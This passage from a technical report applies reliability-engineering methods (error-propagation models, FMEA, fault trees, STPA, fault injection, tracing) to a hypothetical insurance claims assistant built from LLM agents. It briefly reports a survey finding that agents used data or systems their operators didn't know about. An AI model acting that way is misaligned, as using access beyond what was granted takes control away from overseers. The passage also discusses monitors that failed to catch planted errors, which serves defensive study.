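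No person has checked a sample of the records, so the reliability of the form-filling is uncertain. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, which allows a partial check. The origin Claude identified was within one step of that mark in 59% of the runs. It was earlier than the mark in 37 runs, which is reasonable because a failure can originate before the decisive mistake.

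### When a small error grows

A simple model shows why loops matter. Let x(t) be a list of numbers that gives the size of the error in each component after t rounds. Let A be a table of weights, where the entry in row i and column j is the weight with which component i takes up an error from component j. Then:

```
x(t+1) = A x(t)
```

Take three agents that each pass errors to the other two with weight 0.6:

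```
      0    0.6  0.6
A =   0.6  0    0.6
      0.6  0.6  0
```

If all three agents have an error of e, each takes on 0.6e from each of the other two, so its error in the next round is 1.2e. The largest eigenvalue of A is therefore 1.2, and this is the factor by which errors multiply per round in the long run. If only one agent starts with an error, of 0.1, the total error grows to 0.12 after one round, 0.144 after two, and about 0.62 after ten. A check that halves every weight to 0.3 also halves the largest eigenvalue to 0.6, and the same starting error then shrinks to less than 0.001 in ten rounds. In general, a small error grows if the largest eigenvalue is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is below 1.

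These agents do not keep their own errors from one round to the next. If each agent kept half of its error in memory, every 0 on the diagonal of the table would become 0.5. An error of size e in all three agents would then become 0.5e + 0.3e + 0.3e = 1.1e, so errors would grow again even with the check in place. A check on messages that was sufficient may therefore stop being so once agents have memory.

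In a chain without loops, the largest eigenvalue is 0 whatever the weights. Suppose an error of size 1 starts in the document index and each later component picks up 0.9 of the previous component's error. The error is 0.9 in the language model, 0.81 in the eligibility-rule service and 0.729 in the payment tool. In the next round it is zero everywhere, because no component picks it up from the payment tool, but the insurer has already paid the wrong amount. The eigenvalue shows whether errors keep circulating and growing, but an engineer has to multiply the weights along the path to find how much of an error reaches the end of a chain.

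Xie and colleagues use a more elaborate version, in which the numbers are probabilities and so cannot exceed 1. In each round, an agent without the error adopts it with probability β from each agent it reads that has the error, and an agent with the error drops it with probability δ. For small errors, their model reduces to the simple one with a growth factor of 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of a table that has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere. Errors should grow at first when βρ is greater than δ.

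This condition is of little use for predicting spread along a chain. Xie and colleagues passed a harmless codeword down a chain of five agents, for which ρ is 0, so the condition predicts no growth. About 92% of the agents had the codeword by the end. They describe the condition as a heuristic and do not claim that it predicts risk in real use. The condition also assumes that the weights stay constant over time, although an agent may well rely on another agent more for one subject than for another.

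Some loops run through several companies. If the insurer's agent negotiates repair costs with a builder's agent, neither company can see the whole table of weights. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that such interactions can cause failures outside any single organisation's controls.

### Which controls reach an error

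As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and sends contradictory ones back for rewriting. In its fastest mode, the program only labels the remaining claims as uncertain, and in its strictest mode it looks all of them up.

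The final result was free of the planted error in 89% of runs in the fastest mode and 94% in the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. For each usable result, the strictest mode used about 4.5 times as much text processing as self-review and took 218 seconds instead of 92. The averages include the bare false claims that rarely spread anyway, and some results were well below average. In LangGraph, for example, the fastest mode kept only 58.3% of runs free of the error when it looked like company policy. The program also looked claims up in a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and an insurer would need an equivalent for its own claims.

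One test measured how much monitoring helps on its own. Detection kept running, but the program could no longer block messages or send them back. Only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

In LangGraph, the fastest mode reduced the fitted growth factor from 1.65 to 1.12 and the share of agents with the error at the end of a run from 80% to 18%. Because 1.12 is still above 1, the model implies that errors would keep growing in a longer run, but more slowly.

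Wang, Wen and colleagues asked which controls would have reached the errors in the 95 failures. Several controls could count for the same run.

| Control | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused | 70 |
| A task description and limits that stay fixed from the start | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 |
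| A rule for ending runs that make no progress | 38 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |
| Human review | 31 |
| Tests | 20 |

Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have fixed the failure in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have made the same error again. The agents themselves responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the wrong belief.

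The two studies support different conclusions. Xie and colleagues chose the error and the place where it entered, so they can trace later errors to it and credit the improvement to their program. They cannot say how often such errors arise in normal use. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied errors that nobody had planted, but they did not rerun any task with a control in place, so their table gives only their judgements about what would have helped. They also looked only at failures, which excludes any runs in which agents noticed contrary evidence, recovered and succeeded. Their sample therefore does not show that agents nearly always ignore such evidence.

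Neither study provides much evidence about rates in real use, because both used test tasks without human participants and none of the 95 runs changed a system that belonged to someone else. An operator could still use both methods by planting harmless errors in a test copy of the system and reading a sample of successful runs alongside the failed ones.

### Common causes and models that err together

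A common cause can make several components fail even when no failure passes between them. Cloudflare's machines failed because they all received the same file within minutes. Sending a new file to a few machines first would limit this kind of failure, but it would also delay updates that Cloudflare sends often because bots change their tactics quickly. Among other changes, Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere.

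The dependency graph shows a common cause when two components have arrows to the same supplier or model. An insurer that wants an independent judge might therefore get its second model from another company. The graph would then show no common cause, but the models may still make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. But even models that err independently would agree more often than random choice predicts,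 because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds that models favour certain answer positions, which also produces some agreement.

A panel of models that vote makes the consequences easier to see. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, with k for the number of judges and r for the average correlation:

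```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

If the correlation r stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6 effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for 32 models, which provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Both studies used questions from a collection built to study human disagreement and counted any departure from the majority view as an error, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

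Among the strongest models, choosing a different supplier seems to do little to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Pairs of a leading model and an open-weight one (a model whose files anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. Li and colleagues also slightly raised their panels' accuracy by replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker ones that erred differently.

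A small fact-checking study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), also found no benefit from using a checker from another model family. The second stage helped most when its errors differed most from those of the model it replaced, but this pattern is based on only six arrangements and two models.

How often models fail together also depends on the task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions, but on none of 530 math problems. The shared mistakes came from habits the models had in common. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

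For the insurer, the size of the correlation makes a large difference. Suppose the language model and a second model each classify claims as covered or not, and each is wrong on 5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the 20,000 daily claims, which is 50 claims. If each model is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation r, the share of claims on which both are wrong is p² + r p(1 − p). A correlation of 0.42 gives about 450 such claims a day, and 0.07 gives about 115. None of the published correlations comes from insurance claims, so the insurer would have to measure its own by running both models on a few thousand claims with known answers and counting how often they are wrong together.

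## Estimating the harm a component's failure would do

An engineer who has the dependency graph and knows how failures spread can tell which parts of the claims assistant a fault might reach. To decide which fault deserves attention first, she also needs to estimate how likely each component is to fail and how much harm would follow. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, combine the two in a simple measure, where a violation is any breach of what the system may do:

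```
risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation
```

Most agent failures are reportedly benign, but a few are catastrophic. An estimate of average harm can hide those few, so it helps to know whom each component serves.

### Connecting components to the people they serve

Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo (2016), in *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness*, extend the dependency graph upwards for a military scenario. Their graph has layers for objectives, tasks, information and computer assets, so an analyst can follow a broken server up to the objective it endangers. An insurer could do the same with its own tasks. The figures here are invented:

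| Task | People who rely on it | Components it needs | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide small claims automatically | 19,000 customers a day | All except the review queue | Two days |
| Decide large or unclear claims | 1,000 customers a day | All, including the review queue | A week |
| Pay for a hotel when a home is uninhabitable | 20 families a day | Gateway, orchestrating program, review queue, payment tool | Three hours |

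A reviewer approves a fixed sum for hotel payments from the customer's form alone, so families who need a hotel don't depend on the language model. If the model is down for an evening, thousands of claims are delayed but hardly anyone suffers. An outage of the payment tool that same evening would leave a few families with nowhere to sleep. A count of delayed claims would not show this difference in harm.

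NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2) calls for organisations to keep such a picture current, a practice it names "mission dependency and status visualization". The picture maps the resources each essential function depends on and shows their current status. An operator at the insurer would see "hotel payments: unaffected" beside the red light for the language model. The guidance is mainly about attacks, but the picture is just as useful for malfunctions. Its suggested metrics include the time since someone last refreshed the dependency map and the percentage of system elements whose failure the organisation can detect.

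NIST's *Criticality Analysis Process Model* prioritizes systems and components by their importance to the mission and by the risk from their loss or poor operation.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system one component at a time, starting from a list of the components and what each should do. For each, analysts write down the ways it could fail (its failure modes), the likely causes, the effects on the rest of the system, and how anyone would notice. In the traditional version, they then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. The output is a table of failures in order of priority.

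Thinking of failure modes from scratch is hard, so a catalogue from other systems helps. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analyses 385 faults from 40 public software projects for agents and sorts them into 34 types and 14 categories, under four headings: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and infrastructure. (The printed counts add up to only 370.) Infrastructure had the most faults, with 155, and the most common root cause was a mismatch between the data format one component produced and the format another required. Of 145 developers surveyed, about 84% said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience.

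The next table uses six of the categories to look for failures in the claims assistant. The severity levels follow *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), which adapted them from a US military safety standard. A level 1 failure compromises the whole process, which must stop. At level 2 the results are materially wrong, at level 3 they are degraded but usable, and at level 4 the failure has little effect.

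| Fault category | Example | Effect | How staff would notice | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure handling | The orchestrating program treats a missing reply from the model as "covered" | The insurer pays every small claim during an outage | Payments continue while the model is down | 1 |
| Input interpretation | The loading job skips policy wordings in a new format | The index returns old clauses | A customer complains | 2 |
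| Interaction with the model | The prompt is too long and loses its last clause | The summary ignores an exclusion | Perhaps never | 2 |
| Agent lifecycle and state | The payment step runs twice | The customer receives double | The accounts don't balance | 2 |
| User interface | The reviewers' screen shows an old amount | A reviewer approves the wrong sum | A later audit | 2 |
| External access | The credential for the model expires | Claims wait | Error messages within minutes | 3 |

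The expired credential does the least damage and is the easiest to notice.

The counts in the taxonomy don't measure how likely each fault is, because Shah and colleagues worked from developers' reports and repairs, without records of how much anyone used the software. Such reports over-represent faults that crash a program or block its installation. One developer in the survey wanted a clearer place in the taxonomy for failures in which the output "looks correct but is logically wrong". An insurer has most reason to fear these silent failures.

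FMEA also misses combinations of failures, because it examines components one at a time. It is harder to apply to learned components. A valve can stick open or closed, but a language model may describe burst hoses perfectly and slow leaks badly, so "wrong summary" is too coarse to be a useful failure mode. Analysts can divide it by type of claim, but they can't foresee every type, and the supplier's next update may change which types the model gets wrong.

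A language model can draft the table. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), this speeds up the writing and may suggest new failure modes, but the models score severity, likelihood and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the result.

Boston and colleagues, most of them at the company Reins AI, used severity levels to sort alerts from a system that was already running. The system checked accounting documents for 120 fictional companies, and the researchers planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents. In 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,453 findings. Each monitor had a fixed severity level, so nobody had to judge individual findings to sort them. Only the 243 findings at level 2 went to people, and 220 of those came from stray files that the test software had counted by mistake.

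The monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones because the system was treating every document as an invoice, and this larger defect hid the planted errors. Ranking findings by severity cannot help when an error produces no distinctive finding.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works down to its causes. Analysts join the causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all are necessary. If they know the design well, they can use the tree to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic failures that bring the event about. If they also know the probability of each basic failure, they can calculate the probability of the event.

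Take the earlier $9,000 claim for a slow leak, which the policy excludes:

```
The insurer pays the claim
  AND
    The eligibility-rule service accepts it
      OR
        M: the language model reports a sudden escape of water
        D: the service applies a wrong rule
    The reviewer approves it
      OR
        M and R: the model's summary is wrong and the reviewer relies on it
        H: the reviewer misjudges the customer's own form
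```

The minimal cut sets are {M, R}, {M, H} and {D, H}. The first exists only because a developer added the model's summary to the reviewers' screen to save them some reading. Suppose the model misdescribes 2% of such leaks, a reviewer misjudges 5% of the forms she reads, and wrong rules are rare enough to ignore. Without the summary, the insurer would wrongly pay 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of these claims. If reviewers rely on the summary instead of reading the form half the time, the share rises to 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 1.05%, which is roughly ten times as high.

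Fault trees handle combinations of failures well, but they assume that each basic event either happens or doesn't, with a stable probability. A learned component's chance of error depends on its input. A confusing claim may mislead both the model and the reviewer, in which case even the 0.1% is too low. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities unless there is evidence that failures are independent.

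### System-theoretic process analysis

Harm can also occur when no component has failed in the usual sense. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed for such cases and treats safety as a problem of control.

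Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions, to which process, and what feedback comes back. Next they ask how each instruction could be unsafe, and finally they look for scenarios that explain why someone might give or omit it. They produce a list of unsafe control actions and scenarios, with requirements to prevent them.

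At the insurer, one control action is the manager's power to halt payments. It could be unsafe in four ways:

- She does not halt payments while the model is misdescribing leaks.
- She halts all payments on a false alarm, including those for hotels.
- She halts them a day too late.
- She resumes them before engineers have corrected the problem.

In one scenario for the first, her only feedback is a chart of claims per minute, which looks normal throughout. The resulting requirement might be to send her a daily comparison of some summaries with the customers' own forms. FMEA could easily miss this scenario, because the chart works as designed.

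STPA gives no probabilities, so the insurer may end up with a long, unranked list. Analysts must also identify how each controller represents the process it controls. They can find this in ordinary code or by asking a manager, but they cannot reliably extract it from a language model. For agents, even the list of control actions may be incomplete, because an agent that can run any program has no short list of possible instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the combination of unpredictable models and autonomous decisions whose effects compound.

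### The handover between machine and person

Some failures occur at the point where a machine's output reaches a person. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) shows how to analyse this point with an invented air-traffic example. Software recommends changes to an airport's landing schedule, and a controller accepts them or uses her own plan. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. After an aircraft declared a fuel emergency, a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

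The analyst first draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side and marks every point where information passes between them. The analyst then applies a general list of failure modes to each point, adapts those failure modes to the particular job, and traces the causes and effects of each one.

Larwood and colleagues draw their general failure modes from two sets of questions. The first set covers whether a person uses the output as the designer intended, uses it wrongly (misuse), uses it for a harmful purpose (abuse), or ignores it (disuse). The second covers how accurate the machine is, and whether it makes errors that follow a pattern, gives the same answer twice, changes its output greatly after a small change in the input, reports its uncertainty, and handles unusual inputs.

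They find that the recommended landing sequence might change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. They then trace the causes and effects of an incomprehensible recommendation. The cause may be unusual data or a sequence that shifts with every small change in the input. As a result, the controller may learn to ignore the software, or she may follow a recommendation she doesn't understand. A measure that increases trust in the software would make controllers less likely to ignore it but more likely to follow recommendations they don't understand. One suggested safeguard is to watch for unusual patterns in how often operators accept recommendations.

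Larwood and colleagues did not test the method on a real system, so the example shows how it works but not whether it finds failures other methods miss. The method is easy to apply to the claims reviewers, though. A reviewer who approves every claim within seconds may be relying on the summary, and one who always opens the form may have stopped reading it.

### Three calculations

Suppose every claim needs all eight parts of the assistant, and each part is available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The whole assistant is then available for this share of the time:

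```
0.999^8 ≈ 0.992
```

The combined availability is 99.2%, which leaves about 70 hours of downtime a year, although each part alone is down for less than nine. The downtime estimate is slightly too high, because most claims never need the review queue. Since the chain needs every part, overlapping outages reduce the total downtime. It would still be about 70 hours if outages never overlapped, but less than nine if all eight parts always went down together.

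With a backup, the effect is the opposite. Let the main language model fail 1% of the time and a fallback model 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, of the time. Now suppose a tenth of the main model's failures also disable the fallback, perhaps because both run in the same data centre:

```
0.1 × 0.01  +  0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05  =  0.00145
```

The joint failure rate is about 0.15%, nearly three times as high, which means 29 claims a day instead of 10. The shared cause accounts for more than two thirds of that rate. Halving the fallback's own failure rate would only reduce the total to about 0.12%, so the insurer would gain more by moving the fallback to a different data centre. NIST warns that diversity "can be more apparent than real" when systems share libraries and infrastructure.

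The third calculation compares an outage with a silent failure. At 20,000 claims a day, a one-hour outage delays about 833 claims. If the language model starts to get 2% of claims wrong and nobody notices for 36 hours, the damage is:

```
833 claims an hour × 36 hours × 0.02 ≈ 600 wrong claims
```

The outage affects more customers, but most of them wait an hour and are paid correctly. The 600 wrongly decided claims include refusals that leave people without money they are owed, and the insurer has to find those people before it can correct the decisions. On these numbers, the outage is worse only if an hour's delay does more than 72% as much harm as a wrong decision.

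The number of wrong claims grows in proportion to the time to detection, so noticing after 18 hours would halve it.

### Ranking the parts

Birnbaum importance, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in the 1960s, measures how much the system's chance of failure changes with one component's:

```
importance of i = P(system fails, given that i fails)
                  − P(system fails, given that i works)
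```

A value of 1 means that whether the system fails depends only on the component, and 0 means the component makes no difference. When failures are independent, the value is also the rate at which the system's failure probability rises with the component's. A shared cause makes failures dependent, but analysts can account for it by treating the cause as a separate component.

The table combines the earlier examples. Seven parts have no substitute and are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, while the language model has a fallback. The last column is the product of the other two and shows roughly how much each part contributes to system failure.

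| Part | Chance of failure | Birnbaum importance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven parts without a substitute | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.10% |
| The shared cause that stops both models | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.10% |
| The main model, on its own | 0.9% | 0.05 | 0.045% |
| The fallback model, on its own | 5% | 0.009 | 0.045% |

The two least reliable parts are the least important, because each can replace the other. The data centre they share matters as much as the payment tool, but it wasn't on the original list of eight parts.

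This ranking applies to outages, and the main model would rank first for silent errors. Nothing triggers the fallback when the main model returns a well-formed but wrong summary, and no reviewer sees the result on small claims. If the summary gives the wrong cause of damage, the decision is nearly always wrong, so the model's importance is close to 1. An operator who ranked components only by their effect on availability would give the main model the least attention, even though it is the component most likely to cause wrong payments.

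### Testing the estimates with deliberate faults

Fault injection means introducing faults on purpose and observing what happens. NIST lists it among the ways an organisation can challenge its own protections, along with penetration tests and rehearsals. Engineers can also use it to estimate a component's Birnbaum importance directly. They make the component fail in a test copy of the system, record how often the whole system fails, and subtract how often it fails when the component works.

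Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues built a tool for injecting faults into systems of LLM agents (*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, August 2026). It attaches to an existing program at the points where agents call models, use tools or exchange messages. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make an agent's tool time out or disappear, or return malformed output. Each fault appears in the record of the run, so engineers can compare a faulty run with a normal one step by step.

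The researchers tried it on a small demonstration system, in which a planning agent sends its plan to a coding agent, and on ChatDev, in which several agents design, write and test software by talking to one another. Each system did 30 programming tasks five times under three conditions: without a fault, with a one-second delay in the first model call of the planning phase, and with a one-second delay in the message from planner to coder. They divided the extra running time by the delay and called the result amplification.

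| System | Delay | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, a one-second delay was followed by an average of 48 or 59 extra seconds, depending on the type of delay. Seyedghorban and colleagues see this as a local disturbance that cascades through later steps, but it could also be ordinary variation between runs. A pause doesn't change the text the agents receive, but language models often answer differently when they repeat a task, and a few extra rounds of conversation could easily add a minute. The study doesn't report how much running time varied between fault-free runs, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown the delay caused. The means are also far above the medians,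 which suggests that a few very slow runs raise the means. The ranking of the two delays is unstable too, since the message delay has the higher mean and the model delay has the higher median.

The experiment injected only delays. The tool can also return malformed output, but its list of faults does not include false answers in a valid form. The insurer would have to add that fault itself, for instance by changing the cause of damage in 500 summaries in a test copy and counting the wrong payments that result. It should first run the same claims several times without any fault to see how much the results vary.

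### If the probabilities are guesses

Critics can object that nobody has the numbers these calculations need. A manufacturer can measure a valve's failure rate by testing a thousand identical valves, but the language model changes with each update, and its error rate depends on which claims arrive. Published incidents don't supply the missing rates. Pan and colleagues use them only to classify causes and decline to calculate rates, because the reports rarely record how much people used the system. Boston and colleagues planned to rank findings by severity, probability and exposure, but used only severity because they couldn't estimate the other two from a single test system.

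Usage records help in estimating harm, but the estimates remain uncertain. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the number of events varying more than chance alone would predict.

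The objection is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 0.145%, but it gives less reason to doubt the rankings. A component's Birnbaum importance depends only on how the system is built and how reliable the other parts are, not on its own probability of failure. The insurer can therefore know that a wrong summary nearly always leads to a wrong decision on a small claim, even if it doesn't know how often the model writes wrong summaries.

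Engineers can settle some of the remaining questions with ranges. Suppose they can say only that the main model is unavailable between 0.5% and 5% of the time and the fallback between 2% and 20%. The main model's importance for outages then lies between about 0.02 and 0.2, well below the payment tool's 0.99. Its contribution to system failure is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, which is between a tenth and ten times the payment tool's. So the engineers know that the payment tool needs a substitute more urgently, but they have to measure the models' failures before they can say whether the main model or the payment tool causes more downtime.

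Checking a modest sample can narrow the range of an estimate. If reviewers compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the customers' forms and find no errors, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 correct summaries in a row only about 5% of the time. An error rate of 1% would still mean errors in 200 claims a day. The result holds only while the model, the prompt and the mix of claims stay the same, so the reviewers would have to check a new sample after an update from the supplier.

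## Recording what the system does

To compare summaries with customers' forms, reviewers need to know which summary the language model wrote for which claim. The insurer has this information only if its programs saved it at the time. The insurer can't recreate it later, because the model may write a different summary when it reads the same claim again.

Telemetry comes in three forms. A log is a list of dated entries that a component writes about events, such as "paid $1,200 on claim 58213". A metric is a number that a program measures repeatedly, such as payments per minute. A trace records one request's path through all components, and each timed step in it is called a span.

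Metrics take little storage, because a count per minute is only 1,440 numbers a day however many claims arrive, but they don't show what happened to any one customer. Logs do show this, but each log covers a single component, so an engineer has to work out which entries in different logs belong to the same claim. A trace links the records of a claim across components, so the engineer doesn't have to match them.

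### One claim as a trace

The claim for the burst washing-machine hose might leave this trace (the times are invented):

| Span | Parent | Starts after | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Gateway receives the claim | None | 0.00 s | 4.10 s |
| B. Orchestrating program handles it | A | 0.05 s | 4.00 s |
| C. Embedding model converts the description | B | 0.10 s | 0.08 s |
| D. Document index finds two clauses | B | 0.20 s | 0.12 s |
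| E. Language model writes the summary | B | 0.35 s | 2.90 s |
| F. Eligibility-rule service checks the policy | B | 3.30 s | 0.05 s |
| G. Payment tool sends $1,200 | B | 3.40 s | 0.60 s |

All seven spans have the same trace ID, a long random number that the gateway creates when the claim arrives. Each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. Most components record their own spans, but the supplier's servers send the insurer no telemetry, so the orchestrating program records span E by timing its own request. The trace therefore contains nothing about what happened during those 2.9 seconds.

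The orchestrating program hands over the identifiers with every request. On the web they usually travel in a header, a line of text that accompanies the request, in a format that the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e09b2d45f4a6e8b3391fa20c6d857-b19a4c02e67d3f58-01
```

The header contains a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the calling span, and a flag for whether the caller is recording this trace. The payment tool reads the header and starts a span with the same trace ID and the calling span as its parent. Each component sends its finished spans to a collector, where a program assembles them into a tree.

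Suppose a developer changes the library that the orchestrating program uses to call the payment tool, and the new library doesn't send the header. The payment tool receives no trace ID, so it creates a new one. The claim's trace now ends at the eligibility check, and the payment is recorded in a separate trace. Payments still go out, so nobody notices until a customer is paid twice and an engineer can't link her claim to either payment. The engineer can try to match the claim to the payments by time and amount, or search for the claim number if both components recorded it.

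How much of the trace is lost depends on where the break is. If the orchestrating program passed on no identifiers, the embedding model, the index, the rule service and the payment tool would each start a separate trace. A component that forwards the identifiers but records no span leaves only a gap in the timeline, and the spans on either side stay connected.

A reviewer may open a claim a day after the program filed it, so the review queue has to store the identifiers with the claim. When the reviewer opens it, her screen can start a new trace linked to the old one. The claim number stays the same even if the customer sends the form again, so it is worth putting on every span.

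### The OpenTelemetry conventions

An engineer who wants to find every call to one model needs all the programs to use the same name for the same fact. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of such names, which it calls semantic conventions, and one set covers generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the spans for agents and for model calls. Honeycomb, a company that sells observability software, lists the pattern for tool calls as well:

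| Step | Span name |
|---|---|
| An agent starts work | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name |
| A model answers a prompt | `chat` and the model's name |
| An agent uses a tool | `execute_tool` and the tool's name |

Other operations include `embeddings` and `retrieval`, which fit spans C and D of the claim.

On an agent span, only the operation and the provider are always mandatory. The provider is a best guess, because many services offer the same interface as OpenAI and may pass requests on to someone else's model. The conventions therefore record the requested model separately from the model that generated the response. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a program requests "gpt-4" and the reply comes from "gpt-4-0613". An insurer that charts the response model can see the hour when its supplier switched versions, if the supplier labels them honestly.

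Other attributes record the agent's version, the conversation, the data source, the settings for generating text, the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's input and output) and the reason the model stopped. A program records instructions and messages only if the operator opts in. Without them, span E shows that the model took 2.9 seconds to reply and how much text it processed, but not the text itself.

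According to the database company Greptime (2026), the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, which means names can change, and every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 had changed the part on generative AI. For example, version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the provider, and version 1.40 added the span for retrieval. OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep emitting the old names unless the operator chooses the new ones. Two components of one assistant may therefore use different names for the same fact, and a search for one name will miss calls recorded under the other.

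### Records the operator has to add

A trace can follow the conventions perfectly and still lack what an engineer needs to investigate a wrong payment. These records would help with the washing-machine claim:

| Record | Example | What an engineer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model's label, the prompt template and the rule set in force that day | Which other claims a bad update affected |
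| Retrieved passages | The identifier, date and source file of both clauses | Whether the index returned last year's wording |
| Permissions | The credential behind the payment and the $2,000 limit at that moment | Whether the assistant was entitled to pay |
| Outside effects | The bank's reference for the $1,200 | Which payment to reverse |
| Human decisions | For a reviewed claim, the reviewer's verdict and whether she opened the form | Whether she relied on the model's summary |

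The data-source attribute identifies the index but not the clauses retrieved from it, and a stale clause would make this claim go wrong. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine credentials, recommends prioritizing records of authority and effect over complete transcripts. That suits the insurer because the records in the table are short and contain little about the customer's life.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry spans do not record how fresh a remembered item is or where a piece of reasoning came from. If an agent reads a stale memory at step 3, the resulting failure may not be visible until step 18. If the insurer saves approved summaries as examples for later claims, it should copy each summary's date and source into the span whenever the model reads it.

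The source of a model's reasoning is harder to record. The saved prompt for the hose claim contains one clause on sudden escapes of water and another on slow leaks, but no record shows which clause led the model to its conclusion.

### What agent frameworks record

Developers who build with an agent framework mostly get whatever telemetry the framework produces. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a 2026 report by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that current frameworks do not consistently generate the records businesses need to monitor agents.

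A smaller test, The Gauntlet Report's *The Agent Framework Gauntlet*, illustrates the inconsistency. It ran 40 tasks on six frameworks: LangGraph, Pydantic AI, OpenAI Agents, CrewAI, Mastra and smolagents. Mastra produced no usable traces by default, but after further setup it had the best observability of the six.

Hosting platforms can have the same gaps. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists eight in Agentverse, a platform that runs agents for their developers. Agentverse has no traces that follow a request from one agent to another, no dashboards for errors or response times, and no alerts for unusual behaviour. Developers have to fetch the log repeatedly and scan it. The platform keeps only a moving window of recent entries, so they can't look up a failure from last month.

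In Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), only 47% of 165 engineers and technical leads said they could easily trace their systems from end to end when something went wrong. Monte Carlo sells tools for this, so it has an interest in a low figure. A more concrete reason to record permissions and effects is that 63% of the respondents who had deployed quickly had already found an agent using data or systems they didn't know about.

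### When one agent delegates to another

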